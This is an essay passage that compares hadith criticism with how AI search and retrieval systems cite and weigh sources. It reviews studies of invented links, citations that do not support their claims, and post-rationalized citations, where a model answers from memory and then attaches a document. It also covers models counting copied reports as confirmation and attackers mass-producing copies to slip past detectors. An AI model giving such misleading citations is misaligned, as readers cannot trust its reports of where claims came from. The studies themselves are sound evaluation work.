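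Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of links did not open, and 3% to 13% also had no archived copy and were probably invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent did worst, with 18.5% dead and 13.3% probably invented. OpenAI's research agent had 10.1% dead but only 3.5% probably invented, so most of its dead links were to real pages that had since disappeared. Rao and colleagues call their figures for invented links lower bounds, but a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented, which pushes the figures up.

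This problem is largely fixable. When Rao and colleagues let three models check their own links with a small program, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the program but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged. The program could not classify 10 to 20% of links, mostly because sites blocked it or required payment.

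Some links in the Tow Center's test worked but led to a copy. Perplexity Pro cited republished versions of *Texas Tribune* articles for three of ten excerpts, although Perplexity and the *Tribune* had a partnership. The free version of Perplexity cited an unofficial copy. ChatGPT cited the Yahoo News copy of an article from *USA Today*, which blocked ChatGPT's crawler.

*Columbia Journalism Review* counts these as failures because the original publisher loses credit and visitors. By the hadith critics' standard, ChatGPT may have been right to cite Yahoo. If it read the article there, citing *USA Today* would have hidden the intermediary. The best citation names both, so the publisher gets credit and a reader can check whether the copy is accurate. This matters most for unofficial copies, which nobody at the original paper has approved.

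### Whether the page supports the statement

Researchers measure support with two fractions:

citation precision = (citations that support their statement) / (all citations)

citation recall = (statements that their citations support) / (all statements that need a citation)

Suppose an answer makes ten statements that need a citation. Eight have one citation each, and six of these citations support their statement. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. A system could raise its precision by citing sources only for the statements it is most sure of, but this would lower its recall.

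Both measures can miss what matters to the reader. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has two citations for the word "novel", three for the book's title, and none for "three months", the fact the user wanted. Precision would still be 100% if all five citations were accurate.

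Two audits checked whether the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, support the claims the overviews make. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) ran trending searches for 40 days and used a language model to split the overviews into single claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used health questions from a benchmark that physicians helped to write, and a program trained to judge whether a text supports a statement.

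| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March–April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Questions | 55,393 trending searches | 3,611 health questions |
| Overviews that appeared | 7,583 | 3,481 |
| Items checked | 98,020 claims | 12,175 cited statements |
| Compared with | All pages the overview cited | Pages cited for that statement |
| Unsupported | 11.0% | 43.3% |

In Xu and colleagues' audit, about one claim in nine was unsupported. For 7.0% of the claims, no cited page mentioned the claim; for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it; and for 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another. People who rechecked 100 of the verdicts agreed with 98.

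The true rate may be lower because the researchers did not read cited posts on social media or YouTube. If those posts supported every doubtful claim they could have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather claims were also hard to check because forecast pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them.

The figure from Agnoli and colleagues is four times as high and less certain. Their program classified 52.9% of the cited statements as unsupported, but it was stricter than human readers. The table's figure of 43.3% is corrected for this, with a margin of roughly 12 points either way. A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims without a citation. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the pages it cited gave that advice.

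Health was Xu and colleagues' best category, with 94.8% of claims supported (though in only 74 overviews), so the subject doesn't explain the gap. But Agnoli and colleagues' questions averaged 44 words, while most trending searches are only a few words long. The standard also differed, because Xu and colleagues let any page cited anywhere in the overview support a claim, so a citation attached to the wrong sentence would not count as an error. A reader who clicks on the link beside a sentence applies something closer to Agnoli and colleagues' test.

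Better sources would not necessarily solve this problem. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites and the share of supported claims were largely independent. A reader can infer little from a source's good grade about whether the system has reported it correctly. Hadith critics likewise examined contact between narrators separately from their character and memory.

### Whether the model used the page

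Agnoli and colleagues also compared the overviews with what physicians thought a good answer should contain. Overviews whose citations supported them well were no more accurate or complete than the others. Overviews that cited nothing scored 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, against 39.2% for those with citations. One explanation is that the model answered mostly from its training and the system found suitable pages afterwards. The researchers could not confirm this because they could not turn off Google's search and repeat the questions.

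Wallat and colleagues distinguish between a *correct* citation, where the page supports the statement, and a *faithful* one, where the page also helped to cause it. They define a faithful citation of document *a* for statement *s* by three conditions:

- *a* is among the documents that the model retrieved;
- *a* supports *s*;
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and one retrieved document says that it is Berlin. Any model can answer this from memory. If it does so and then attaches the document, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and the reader can't tell it from a faithful one. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. It is harmless in this case, but on a disputed question it makes the model's own answer look like the source's.

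A developer can check the first condition with more certainty than a hadith critic could check a meeting, since software can log every page it opens. An outsider without the log, like Muslim, can judge only whether contact was likely. Dates can still rule contact out. If a model's training ended in January and it did not search, it can't have read a study published in March. The log, like any provenance record, doesn't show whether the third condition is met.

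Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization by having Command R+, a model Cohere built for RAG, answer real search questions with citations. They copied a phrase of a few words from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into a different document and asked again. A model that cites what it has used should ignore the added phrase. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when the model had considered it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

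Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5, a smaller open model, and added a control. They measured

effect = P(model cites the document | phrase added) − P(model cites the document | no phrase added)

The control makes a large difference for documents that the model already cited for something else. On one set of questions, the model cited such a document somewhere in its answer in all 69 cases without the added phrase, because the researchers had picked documents that it was already citing. After they added the phrase, it cited the document in 58 of the 69 cases, which would look like strong evidence of post-rationalization without the control. Some of the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found may have a similar explanation.

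For retrieved passages that the model had not cited, which are the main result, the effect was 14.0% and 14.8% on two sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, or about one citation in seven. It was 9.1% on a third set and 2.9% on questions about other web pages. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

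Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one cited slightly less faithfully. This is unsurprising if the training rewards correct answers but does not penalize wrong citations.

Both experiments show that citations can follow matching words, but they don't show that the answers came from memory. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the added words are in the passage, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Replacing the passage with a contradictory one, as described earlier, is a more direct test.

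### Chains of AI programs

In a "deep research" system, several AI programs pass material along before a reader sees it. One searches, another takes notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. Comparing the report with the original pages reveals errors but not where they came from. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares each program's output with what that program had received, and traces errors in the report back link by link. The ISNAD framework similarly calls for a record of each claim's path, which Raja contrasts with a list of documents for the whole answer.

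Hirsch and colleagues tested three leading open-source systems. In the best, Nvidia's AI-Q, citations supported 58.7% of the statements that needed them, compared with 7.1% in the worst. Programs that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in about 1 to 15% of their output, while AI-Q's note-taking program, which combined several documents, made mistakes in 71% of its sentences. Some of these mistakes were inventions, and others were missing or incomplete citations. In one chain, a search program made up a claim, and the next two programs passed it on accurately.

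The orchestrator still introduced 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, although it made mistakes in only 31% of its sentences. Much of what the note-taker wrote never reached the report. Another system's orchestrator sometimes cited the number of an internal note instead of a web page. Such a citation correctly identifies where the orchestrator got the claim, but readers can't use it.

Hirsch and colleagues then removed a link from the chain by giving AI-Q's orchestrator the original excerpts instead of the notes. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1%, and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. The test covered only 50 questions, and the gain in recall is not much larger than the margin of error on either recall figure, so the improvement in precision is more convincing.

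### A study cited from a news summary

Suppose a medical journal publishes a study of 2,000 patients over 65 who took warfarin. Within a year, 4% of those who also took ibuprofen had serious bleeding, compared with 2% of the others. The researchers warn that the ibuprofen users were in worse health to begin with. The *Gazette* reports that "ibuprofen doubles the risk of bleeding for people on blood thinners" and links to the study. The journal blocks the AI system's crawler, so the system retrieves only the *Gazette* article. The system tells a patient that "a study found that ibuprofen doubles the risk of bleeding in people who take blood thinners" and cites the journal.

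The link opens a real page, but the page only partly supports the statement, because the study covered one blood thinner in older patients and did not show that ibuprofen caused the extra bleeding. A program that checks citations might still approve the citation, since 4% is twice 2%. The model did not use the study, and the system's log would show that the model never opened it. The citation omits the *Gazette*, which introduced both errors.

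If the *Gazette* had summarized the study perfectly, the citation would have been correct but still unfaithful. The patient would have lost nothing that time. But a system that cites this way gives the same citation whether the summary is good or bad, so its readers can't tell when to be careful.

An honest citation would read: "According to the *Gazette*'s report on a journal study, ibuprofen doubles the risk of bleeding in people who take blood thinners. I could not open the study." It would link to the *Gazette* as the source and to the study for the patient or a pharmacist to check. Al-Awza'i's student had to make the same kind of distinction when he described how he had received the book. If the system can later open the study, it should read it, limit the claim to older patients on warfarin, mention the difference in health, and cite the journal alone.

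## Separating independent confirmation from repetition

Critics could not detect a made-up saying with a borrowed isnad by grading transmitters and checking whether they had been in contact, so they also looked for other versions of a report. But another version is only useful if it didn't come from the first, which can be hard to establish on the web because copying is so easy.

### Parallels and witnesses

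Brown's account for the Yaqeen Institute describes two kinds of corroboration. A *mutaba'a* ("parallel") is another transmitter's narration of the same report from the same teacher, and it shows that the teacher taught the report. A *shahid* ("witness") is a version that goes back to the Prophet through another Companion, or a report that he said something similar on another occasion. It shows that the Prophet expressed the idea, and it may use different words if the meaning is the same.

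Suppose the *Gazette*'s reporter hears the mayor announce that the swimming pool will close. If two colleagues write articles from her notes, their agreement shows only what she wrote down. If a radio reporter who was also in the room gives the same account, that is evidence of what the mayor said.

Ibn Hibban asked whether Hammad's report had support at one level of the chain after another. Hammad received the report from Ayyub, who received it from Ibn Sirin, who received it from Abu Hurayra. The closer to Abu Hurayra a second chain joins this one, the fewer people the report depends on. Ibn Hibban's questions also helped critics trace errors.

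| Someone else narrates the report from | Kind of support | The report still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Ayyub | Parallel | Ayyub, Ibn Sirin and Abu Hurayra |
| Ibn Sirin | Parallel | Ibn Sirin and Abu Hurayra |
| Abu Hurayra | Parallel | Abu Hurayra |
| The Prophet | Witness | No single person |

Ibn Hibban would accept a second student's version, even if that student was weak, as confirmation that Hammad had taught the report. Further back in the chain, he looked for versions from reliable transmitters. Early critics called a report *munkar* ("unacceptable") if it lacked support at some level, though they made exceptions for outstanding transmitters.

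### Where chains meet

A common link is a transmitter at whom chains that look separate converge. From him back to the Prophet, they are one chain and count once. Ten students who agree can show almost beyond doubt that their teacher narrated a report, but not that he was right. If he passes on 80% of reports accurately, and there is no other evidence, the report has at most an 80% chance of being accurate, whether he had ten students or a thousand. (Some historians go further and argue that a common link may have invented the report.)

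*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a similar rule to judge the citations of AI search programs, grouping the cited pages by "evidence root". Two sites that republish one press release share a root and count once, while reports by two journalists who separately interviewed people about the same event have different roots. An answer passes only if its citations cover at least two roots.

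Hawramani (2019), in *Mathematical Hadith Verification With Information Theory*, puts the common-link rule into numbers. The method, now called HadithRank, gives every transmitter a default reliability of 0.6 and works from the latest transmitters back to the earliest:

score of a transmitter = 0.6 × [1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₖ)]

Here s₁ to sₖ are the scores of the people who narrated the report from him. The last transmitter in a chain scores 0.6. Two Companions whose reports reached a collector directly would together give 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%.

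Hawramani compares two hadiths about music. The first, in which the Prophet allows two girls to sing in his house, has many chains and scores 21.7%. All its chains pass through the Prophet's wife Aisha and her nephew Urwa, so no number of later transmitters could have raised the score above 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The second, which condemns musical instruments, has a single chain of six transmitters and scores 0.6⁶, or 4.7%.

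Hawramani concludes that the first hadith is 4.6 times as strong as the one with a single chain. This figure depends heavily on the 0.6, which Hawramani chose because it spread the scores out and matched an experienced reader's intuitions. With 0.9 instead, the single chain would score 53% and the first hadith at most 81%, so the ratio could not exceed about 1.5. The scores are more useful for ranking hadiths than as probabilities.

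HadithRank combines parallel transmitters with the same formula that TruthFinder used for websites, and both assume that the sources did not copy or influence one another. The published program also breaks the common-link rule, because it detects a repeated name only among the students of one teacher. Suppose a man claims to have heard a saying from ten Companions, and nobody else reports it from any of them. The saying depends entirely on his word, so its score should not exceed 60%, but the program counts him as ten people and returns 98.8%. A website could exploit the same flaw by crediting a claim to ten experts whom nobody else has interviewed.

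### When did the bridge reopen?

A small example shows how much the counting matters. Suppose a bridge reopened in either 2017 or 2018, and the two years are equally likely before we consult any sources. Five websites each give a year. Site A is right 90% of the time, and sites B, C, D and E are each right 80% of the time. A and B give 2017, while C, D and E give 2018.

By Bayes' rule, an independent source that is right with probability p multiplies the odds for its answer by p / (1 − p). That is 9 for A and 4 for each of the others. If all five are independent,

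odds of 2018 to 2017 = (4 × 4 × 4) : (9 × 4) = 64 : 36

and 2018 has a 64% chance of being right. If D and E copied C, they add nothing, and

odds of 2018 to 2017 = 4 : (9 × 4) = 4 : 36

so 2017 has a 90% chance. The grades of the five sites are the same in both cases. Even a system that graded every source perfectly would get this question wrong if it missed the copying.

The system doesn't need to be sure that D and E copied C. If the bridge reopened in 2017, three independent sites would all get the year wrong with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. If D and E copied C, that probability would be 20%, because only C would have to make the mistake. Copying makes the shared mistake 25 times as likely, so 2017 comes out slightly ahead even if the system starts with only a 4% suspicion that D and E copy C.

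### Shared mistakes

Sites seldom disclose that they copy, so a system has to infer copying from what they publish. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) uses shared mistakes as evidence of copying. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sites often agree when they are right but rarely make the same mistake.

Their example has five sites that list where five computer scientists work. Site 1 is right about everyone. Sites 4 and 5 copied site 3, and site 5 introduced a new error while copying. In the table, "Wisconsin" and "Washington" refer to the universities.

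| | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | MIT | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | UC Irvine | Google |
| Site 2 | Berkeley | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | AT&T | Google |
| Site 3 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| Site 4 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| Site 5 | Microsoft | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |

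A majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. Without sites 4 and 5, it gets everyone right except Carey, for whom the three remaining sites each give a different answer. Site 1 has the best record on the other four people, so giving it more weight settles the tie over Carey too.

Dong and colleagues calculate the chance that two sites are connected by copying. Their formula amounts to

odds of copying = prior odds × (1 + cε/(1 − ε))^kₜ × (1 − c + cn/ε)^k_f × (1 − c)^k_d

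where kₜ is the number of right answers the two sites share, k_f the number of wrong answers they share, and k_d the number of questions on which they differ. A site that answers for itself is wrong with probability ε, each question has n possible wrong answers, and a copier copies a share c of its answers.

With the illustrative values ε = 0.2, n = 10 and c = 0.8, each shared right answer multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared mistake by 40.2, and each difference by 0.2. One shared mistake is therefore as strong a sign of copying as about 20 shared right answers. If any two sites start with a 20% chance of being connected, that chance rises above 99.9% for sites 3 and 4, which share three mistakes, and falls below 2% for sites 1 and 2.

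The formula requires knowing which answers are wrong, which in turn requires knowing who copied. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating the two. The starting point could matter a great deal. If the majority's answers were taken as true, the same formula would put the chance of copying at 95% for sites 1 and 2 and only 38% for sites 3 and 4, because sites 1 and 2, the better pair, would seem to share mistakes. Including a few questions with independently known answers would prevent this.

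The method still gives some weight to what a copier publishes, since the copier may have checked some items or added its own. A site that copies from one other keeps 1 − c of a vote, or 0.2 in this example. In the bridge case, C, D and E would then have 1.4 votes in total, against 2 for A and B. To identify the copier, Dong and colleagues compare the accuracy of the shared answers with each site's overall accuracy. A site whose overall accuracy is much higher or lower than that of the shared answers probably copied them.

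Two sources can make the same mistake without copying. Two people may misread the same faded sign or confuse the same pair of cities. An extended version of the method takes into account that some wrong answers are more common than others.

### Copied news

*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, a paper from the same period by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions two stories that had recently spread from source to source, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines. News articles are harder to compare than lists of employers, but their wording gives a system more evidence about whether one copied another.

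Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how common such copying is in 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019. They cut the beginning of each article into overlapping sequences of five words and calculated

similarity = (sequences found in both articles) / (sequences found in either)

Two articles from different outlets counted as near-copies if their similarity score was about 0.6 or higher. By this measure, 18.9% of the articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share must be higher because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection, so many articles' near-copies were missing from it.

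Of 150 matched pairs classified with the help of an AI program, 52 shared a news agency story, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated, 8 reproduced a press release and one came from an aggregator. The other 27 were false matches, mostly caused by shared text such as login notices. A system could therefore catch much of this copying with a list of who owns which newspaper and a search for agency credits.

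Comparing word sequences caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 rewrites that three language models produced. Metales and colleagues therefore measured the share of names, figures and quotations in the later article that were missing from the earlier one. They treated a share below 0.4 as a sign of copying, because a rewrite seldom adds anything, while a reporter who covers an event independently usually finds another witness or another number.

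This test caught 91% of one model's rewrites, and 74% when the model was told to add invented details. It wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the pairs of articles that journalists at two outlets had based on the same agency story or press release, because journalists usually add some material of their own. The pairs it missed would still count as independent confirmation of whatever the agency story or press release claimed.

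### What language models do with repetition

A system that leaves the counting to its language model takes a considerable risk. Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts, such as two birth dates for an invented woman called Sarah Kim. Each fact appeared in a table with an invented source, and the model had to choose between the two. The researchers measured

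source preference = P(answer | sources named) − P(answer | sources not named)

and showed every pair in both orders, because many models favor whichever table comes first or second. The preference for government bodies and newspapers over individuals, mentioned earlier, appeared in 11 of the 13 models.

The researchers then set a government body against social media users in three ways.

| Support for the social media claim | Average change in source preference |
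|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points |

In the first two cases, all 13 models switched to the social media claim. In the third, they generally stayed with the government's answer, even though two users supported the other one. The models responded mainly to text that appeared twice. A hadith critic would have counted a second person as possible corroboration and given no credit to one person for repeating himself.

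Schuster and colleagues found that telling the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them helped only a little. The effect of repetition became weaker, but only the largest Llama model returned to the order of preference it had shown without repetition.

Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned a small Gemma 3 model to give the same answers when a table was repeated as the original model gave when it wasn't. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.55, or by 79.2%, when the model compared a claim from a government body with an unsourced one. The model also kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government there. When the comparison was between government and social media, the cut was 78.3%. Both results are encouraging because the training examples included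 only newspapers and private individuals. But the researchers trained only one small model this way, and nobody knows whether the method would work on ordinary documents.

The experiment was artificial in that the sources and facts were invented and the models had to choose between two equally plausible answers without reasoning first. Allowing them to reply that the question couldn't be answered made less difference than one might expect, since most models seldom did so and 11 of 13 again ranked the source types in the same order. Real documents differ in style and detail, which could make repetition either less obvious or more persuasive. Schuster and colleagues point out that one could simply have deleted the duplicate in their experiment, which is harder with real documents.

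Metales and colleagues gave four models text reports instead of tables and asked whether a claim was true. The table shows how often each model accepted lies about invented people, about whom it had no knowledge of its own.

| | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three different wordings | Three copies with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
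| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% | 0% |

Llama and phi4 treated copies as confirmation despite the note. Llama accepted nothing when all three copies came from one outlet, which seems to conflict with the finding that repetition by a single source is enough. But the models Schuster and colleagues tested had to pick one of two answers and could not reject both. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any single report, so removing copies could have little effect on its answers.

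Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected in response to the note. It accepted 64% of the false claims when given one report, so it should have accepted about 64% when given three copies of that report. Instead it rejected everything, including true claims, apparently because it treated the note as a warning about the story. A designer should therefore remove duplicates before the model sees them, rather than leave them in and add a note.

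Newer models can do much better when they have the facts they need. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports, three from each of two sources. The prompt stated that each report was right 65% of the time and how strongly errors in reports from the same source were correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all 998 cases of one comparison. When the prompt described the correlation only in words and left out some of the figures, they came that close in 319 and 435 cases, respectively. Real retrieval systems seldom have even this partial information.

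Shao and colleagues also show that counting each source once is too strict a rule, except for pure copies. Three reporters who interview the same mayor all depend on what the mayor tells them, but each may catch a detail that another misheard. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth less the more closely their errors are connected.

| Correlation between the errors | Three agreeing reports are worth |
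|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 independent reports |
| 0.3 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 |
| 1 (pure copies) | 1.00 |

When the errors were independent, telling Opus and Sol to use only the earliest report from each source made their answers worse, because they followed the instruction and discarded good evidence.

Medical reviewers have long dealt with this problem because one clinical trial may lead to several papers. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) cites the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, whose guidance is to link all reports of a study but keep the useful information from each. Language models that check medical claims tend to give such papers too much weight, even when they can recognize that the papers come from one trial. A patient who asks about ibuprofen and warfarin might read that five studies agree when only one study was done.

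The model that reads the documents is not fully independent of them either. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found across twelve models that a wrong answer persuades a model more if the model was already inclined to give it. If one language model writes a mistaken article and a similar model checks it, the second may accept the mistake because it would have made the same one. Its approval should then count for less than approval from a checker with different weaknesses.

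### Mass-produced copies

If a detector misses even a few copies, an attacker gains by making more. Metales and colleagues simulated a system that accepts a claim once two apparently independent chains support it. Their detector catches 92% of lightly edited copies. With ten copies, the chance that at least one slips through and passes for a second source is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 57%

With 50 copies, it would be over 98%. Requiring a third or fourth chain would only raise the number of copies an attacker needs, and it would also block true stories reported by only one newspaper.

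Removing the copies and then letting a model judge the remaining evidence worked better than counting chains. In a test on 15,084 real articles, some with false claims inserted, phi4 accepted 57 to 67% of the false claims when it saw every report. When it saw one report from each detected chain, it accepted 9% of those spread by plain copies, 14% of those spread by rewrites, and 34% of those spread by rewrites with invented details. Its acceptance of true claims also fell by 2.4 percentage points. Neither method catches two outlets that agree on a lie in advance and write it up separately, because neither report is a copy of the other.

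The Pravda network, the best-known mass producer of copies, is a group of about 150 websites that look like separate news outlets but mostly republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that the network had published 3.6 million articles in the previous year. NewsGuard also asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread, and they repeated the stories in 33% of their answers.

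Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed the scale of the problem later that year in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*. In their test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, often with a warning. They argue that chatbots cite these sites mainly when few reliable ones cover the subject, rather than because the network has flooded the models with copies. NewsGuard's choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. It asked only about stories it knew to be false, and it worded some questions to lead or trick the chatbot. NewsGuard also sells AI companies data for catching such stories. The chatbots in both tests are now old.

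The two explanations call for different remedies. If the number of copies misleads a chatbot, merging them into one source should help. But if the chatbot finds nothing else on the subject, it will still take its answer from the one source left after merging 150 sites. In that case, a minimum grade for lone sources, like the one on Ibn Abi Hatim's scale, would help more.

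## Testing the content apart from the source

A medical guideline from an excellent publisher can still contain a misprint, and the publisher's record won't reveal it. Hadith critics knew that reliable transmitters can err too, and al-Khalili (d. 1054) warned against declaring a hadith authentic merely because its isnad ran through al-Zuhri or another master.

### Hidden defects and anomalous reports

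Critics used the word *'illa* ("defect") for a hidden flaw in a report whose isnad looked sound. According to Brown's *Authenticating Hadith and the History of Hadith Criticism* (Yaqeen Institute, 2021), they found these flaws by gathering every version of a report and working out which were the most reliable. Often someone had attributed to the Prophet what a Companion or a later scholar had said. Al-Daraqutni (d. 995) found such a case in Muslim's collection, in a report about how believers will see God on the Day of Judgment. After comparing all the versions, he concluded that the words came from Ibn Abi Layla, a member of the generation after the Companions.

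Additions were another common flaw. Sufyan ibn Uyayna narrated that the Prophet used to seek refuge with God from four things. He admitted that the original had listed three, and that he had added one but no longer knew which.

A report was *shadhdh* ("anomalous") if a reliable transmitter contradicted better or more numerous ones. Muslim rejected a version from Shu'ba, one of the most careful transmitters, in which the Prophet said "Amen" silently during prayer, because many other reports had him saying it aloud. Malik's lone report about the Prophet's helmet was not *shadhdh*, because nobody contradicted it.

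A retrieval system could look for an 'illa in a famous quotation by collecting its versions and checking the attributions in the earliest ones. This works only while the versions survive. By the 1400s, critics no longer had the notebooks and dictation records that al-Daraqutni had used, as al-Suyuti admitted. A system that filters out duplicates before passing results to its language model should therefore still keep the duplicates in its index.

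### Did the critics judge content?

A critic can compare versions of a report without asking whether it could be true. The historian Ignaz Goldziher argued around 1890 that Muslim critics never asked this, and would accept a crude anachronism if the isnad was correct. Alfred Guillaume, Joseph Schacht and many others agreed. According to *Hadith Criticism between Traditionists and Jurisprudents*, Muslims also came to treat the question of whether these critics had judged content as a proxy for whether their tradition needed far-reaching reform.

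Those who disagreed with Goldziher had weak evidence. They cited stories of the Prophet's wife Aisha rejecting reports, which survive only in much later books. They also cited al-Khatib al-Baghdadi's list of content tests, which dates from the eleventh century and came from rationalist theologians. Brown (2008), in *How We Know Early Ḥadīth Critics Did Matn Criticism*, instead collected fifteen explicit examples from ninth- and tenth-century works. They include these:

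- Al-Bukhari rejected a prediction that the signs of the Day of Judgment would come after the year 200 of the Islamic calendar, because that year had passed without any.
- Muslim rejected a report that made five chapters of the Qur'an each equal to a quarter of the whole, which adds up to five quarters.
- Someone asked Ibn al-Mubarak about a report that seventy prophets had blessed lentils. He replied that not even one had, and that lentils cause bloating.

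Brown also explains why such examples are hard to find. The critics' opponents, the Mu'tazilites, were rationalist theologians who judged hadiths by reason and the Qur'an and mocked the critics' obsession with isnads. One of them, al-Jubba'i, accepted one hadith and rejected another with the same isnad because the second conflicted with free will. Hadith critics thought this put human opinion above the Prophet's word. Brown argues that they therefore presented their own objections to content as criticism of the isnad. For example, al-Bukhari called a hadith naming the first three caliphs as the Prophet's successors "not corroborated", but his reason was that two Companions had said the Prophet appointed no successor.

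The fifteen examples prove that early critics judged content, but not how often. Brown's evidence for the frequency is that many hadiths in early books on weak transmitters reappear in later books of forgeries, whose authors cited their content as a reason for rejecting them. This evidence is weaker, because the later authors drew on the earlier books, and a careless forger may get both the isnad and the facts wrong. Other scholars also accepted some of these reports. For example, al-Hakim declared the prediction about the year 200 authentic.

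If Brown is right, some grades for transmitters were partly judgments of content. Ibn Ma'in called one man unreliable because he had narrated a prediction of what would happen in a particular year. Grading sources this way is reasonable, but a system that lowers a website's grade because a claim looks false can't then use the lower grade as a further reason to reject that claim, because that would count the same evidence twice.

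### What to check a claim against

A retrieval system can compare a claim with other retrieved documents, with a trusted database, or with what its language model learned in training.

A system can easily retrieve other documents to check a claim against, but their agreement is weak evidence if they were copied from one another. When they disagree, the model may also rely on the wrong one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a model can answer with an obsolete fact even when the system has also retrieved the correction, though the test used artificial data and covered only two models from one family.

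A database of drug interactions is much better evidence about ibuprofen and warfarin, but it doesn't cover most claims, and somebody has to keep it up to date. The ISNAD framework compares new claims with those already in its knowledge base, so an early mistake there could make a later, true claim look wrong.

The model's memory covers far more subjects, but nobody can look up where a remembered fact came from. Memory can also be inconsistent, so that a model gives different answers when the same question is worded differently. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists this as a separate kind of conflict.

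### When memory and documents disagree

ClashEval, a 2024 test by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, showed that false documents could override a model's correct answers, especially when the model was less confident in them. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) also found that documents overrode answers more easily when models were less confident. Answers about Olympic winners changed more easily than answers about capital cities, and larger models relied more on their memory.

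*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested whether telling a model to check a document helps. The models first answered each question without a document, to show what they already knew. They then answered it with a passage that supported either the right answer or a planted false one. One prompt told the model to use both its own knowledge and the passage, and to give the answer it believed. Another told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but to treat it as the primary basis for the answer. The table gives percentages for 1,827 questions about events before the models' training ended.

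| | False answer adopted, first prompt | False answer adopted, checking prompt | Right with true passage, first prompt | Right with true passage, checking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.3 | 62.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 77.4 | 55.9 |

The checking prompt made the models worse with both kinds of passage. A well-written falsehood is relevant and consistent, so it passes the prompt's checks. The order of priority seems to have caused most of the decline. On recent events, o4-mini adopted 82.3% of false answers with the first prompt, 97.3% when told to put the passage first without checking it, and 95.6% with the checking prompt. The prompts also differed in other wording, so these figures don't isolate the effect exactly.

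Lai and Huang then warned the models that the passage might be misleading and told them to rely on their own knowledge. On the older events, this warning recovered 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that the checking prompt had displaced. It changed accuracy with true passages by less than one percentage point. On recent events, o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the false answers, since it had little knowledge of those events to rely on.

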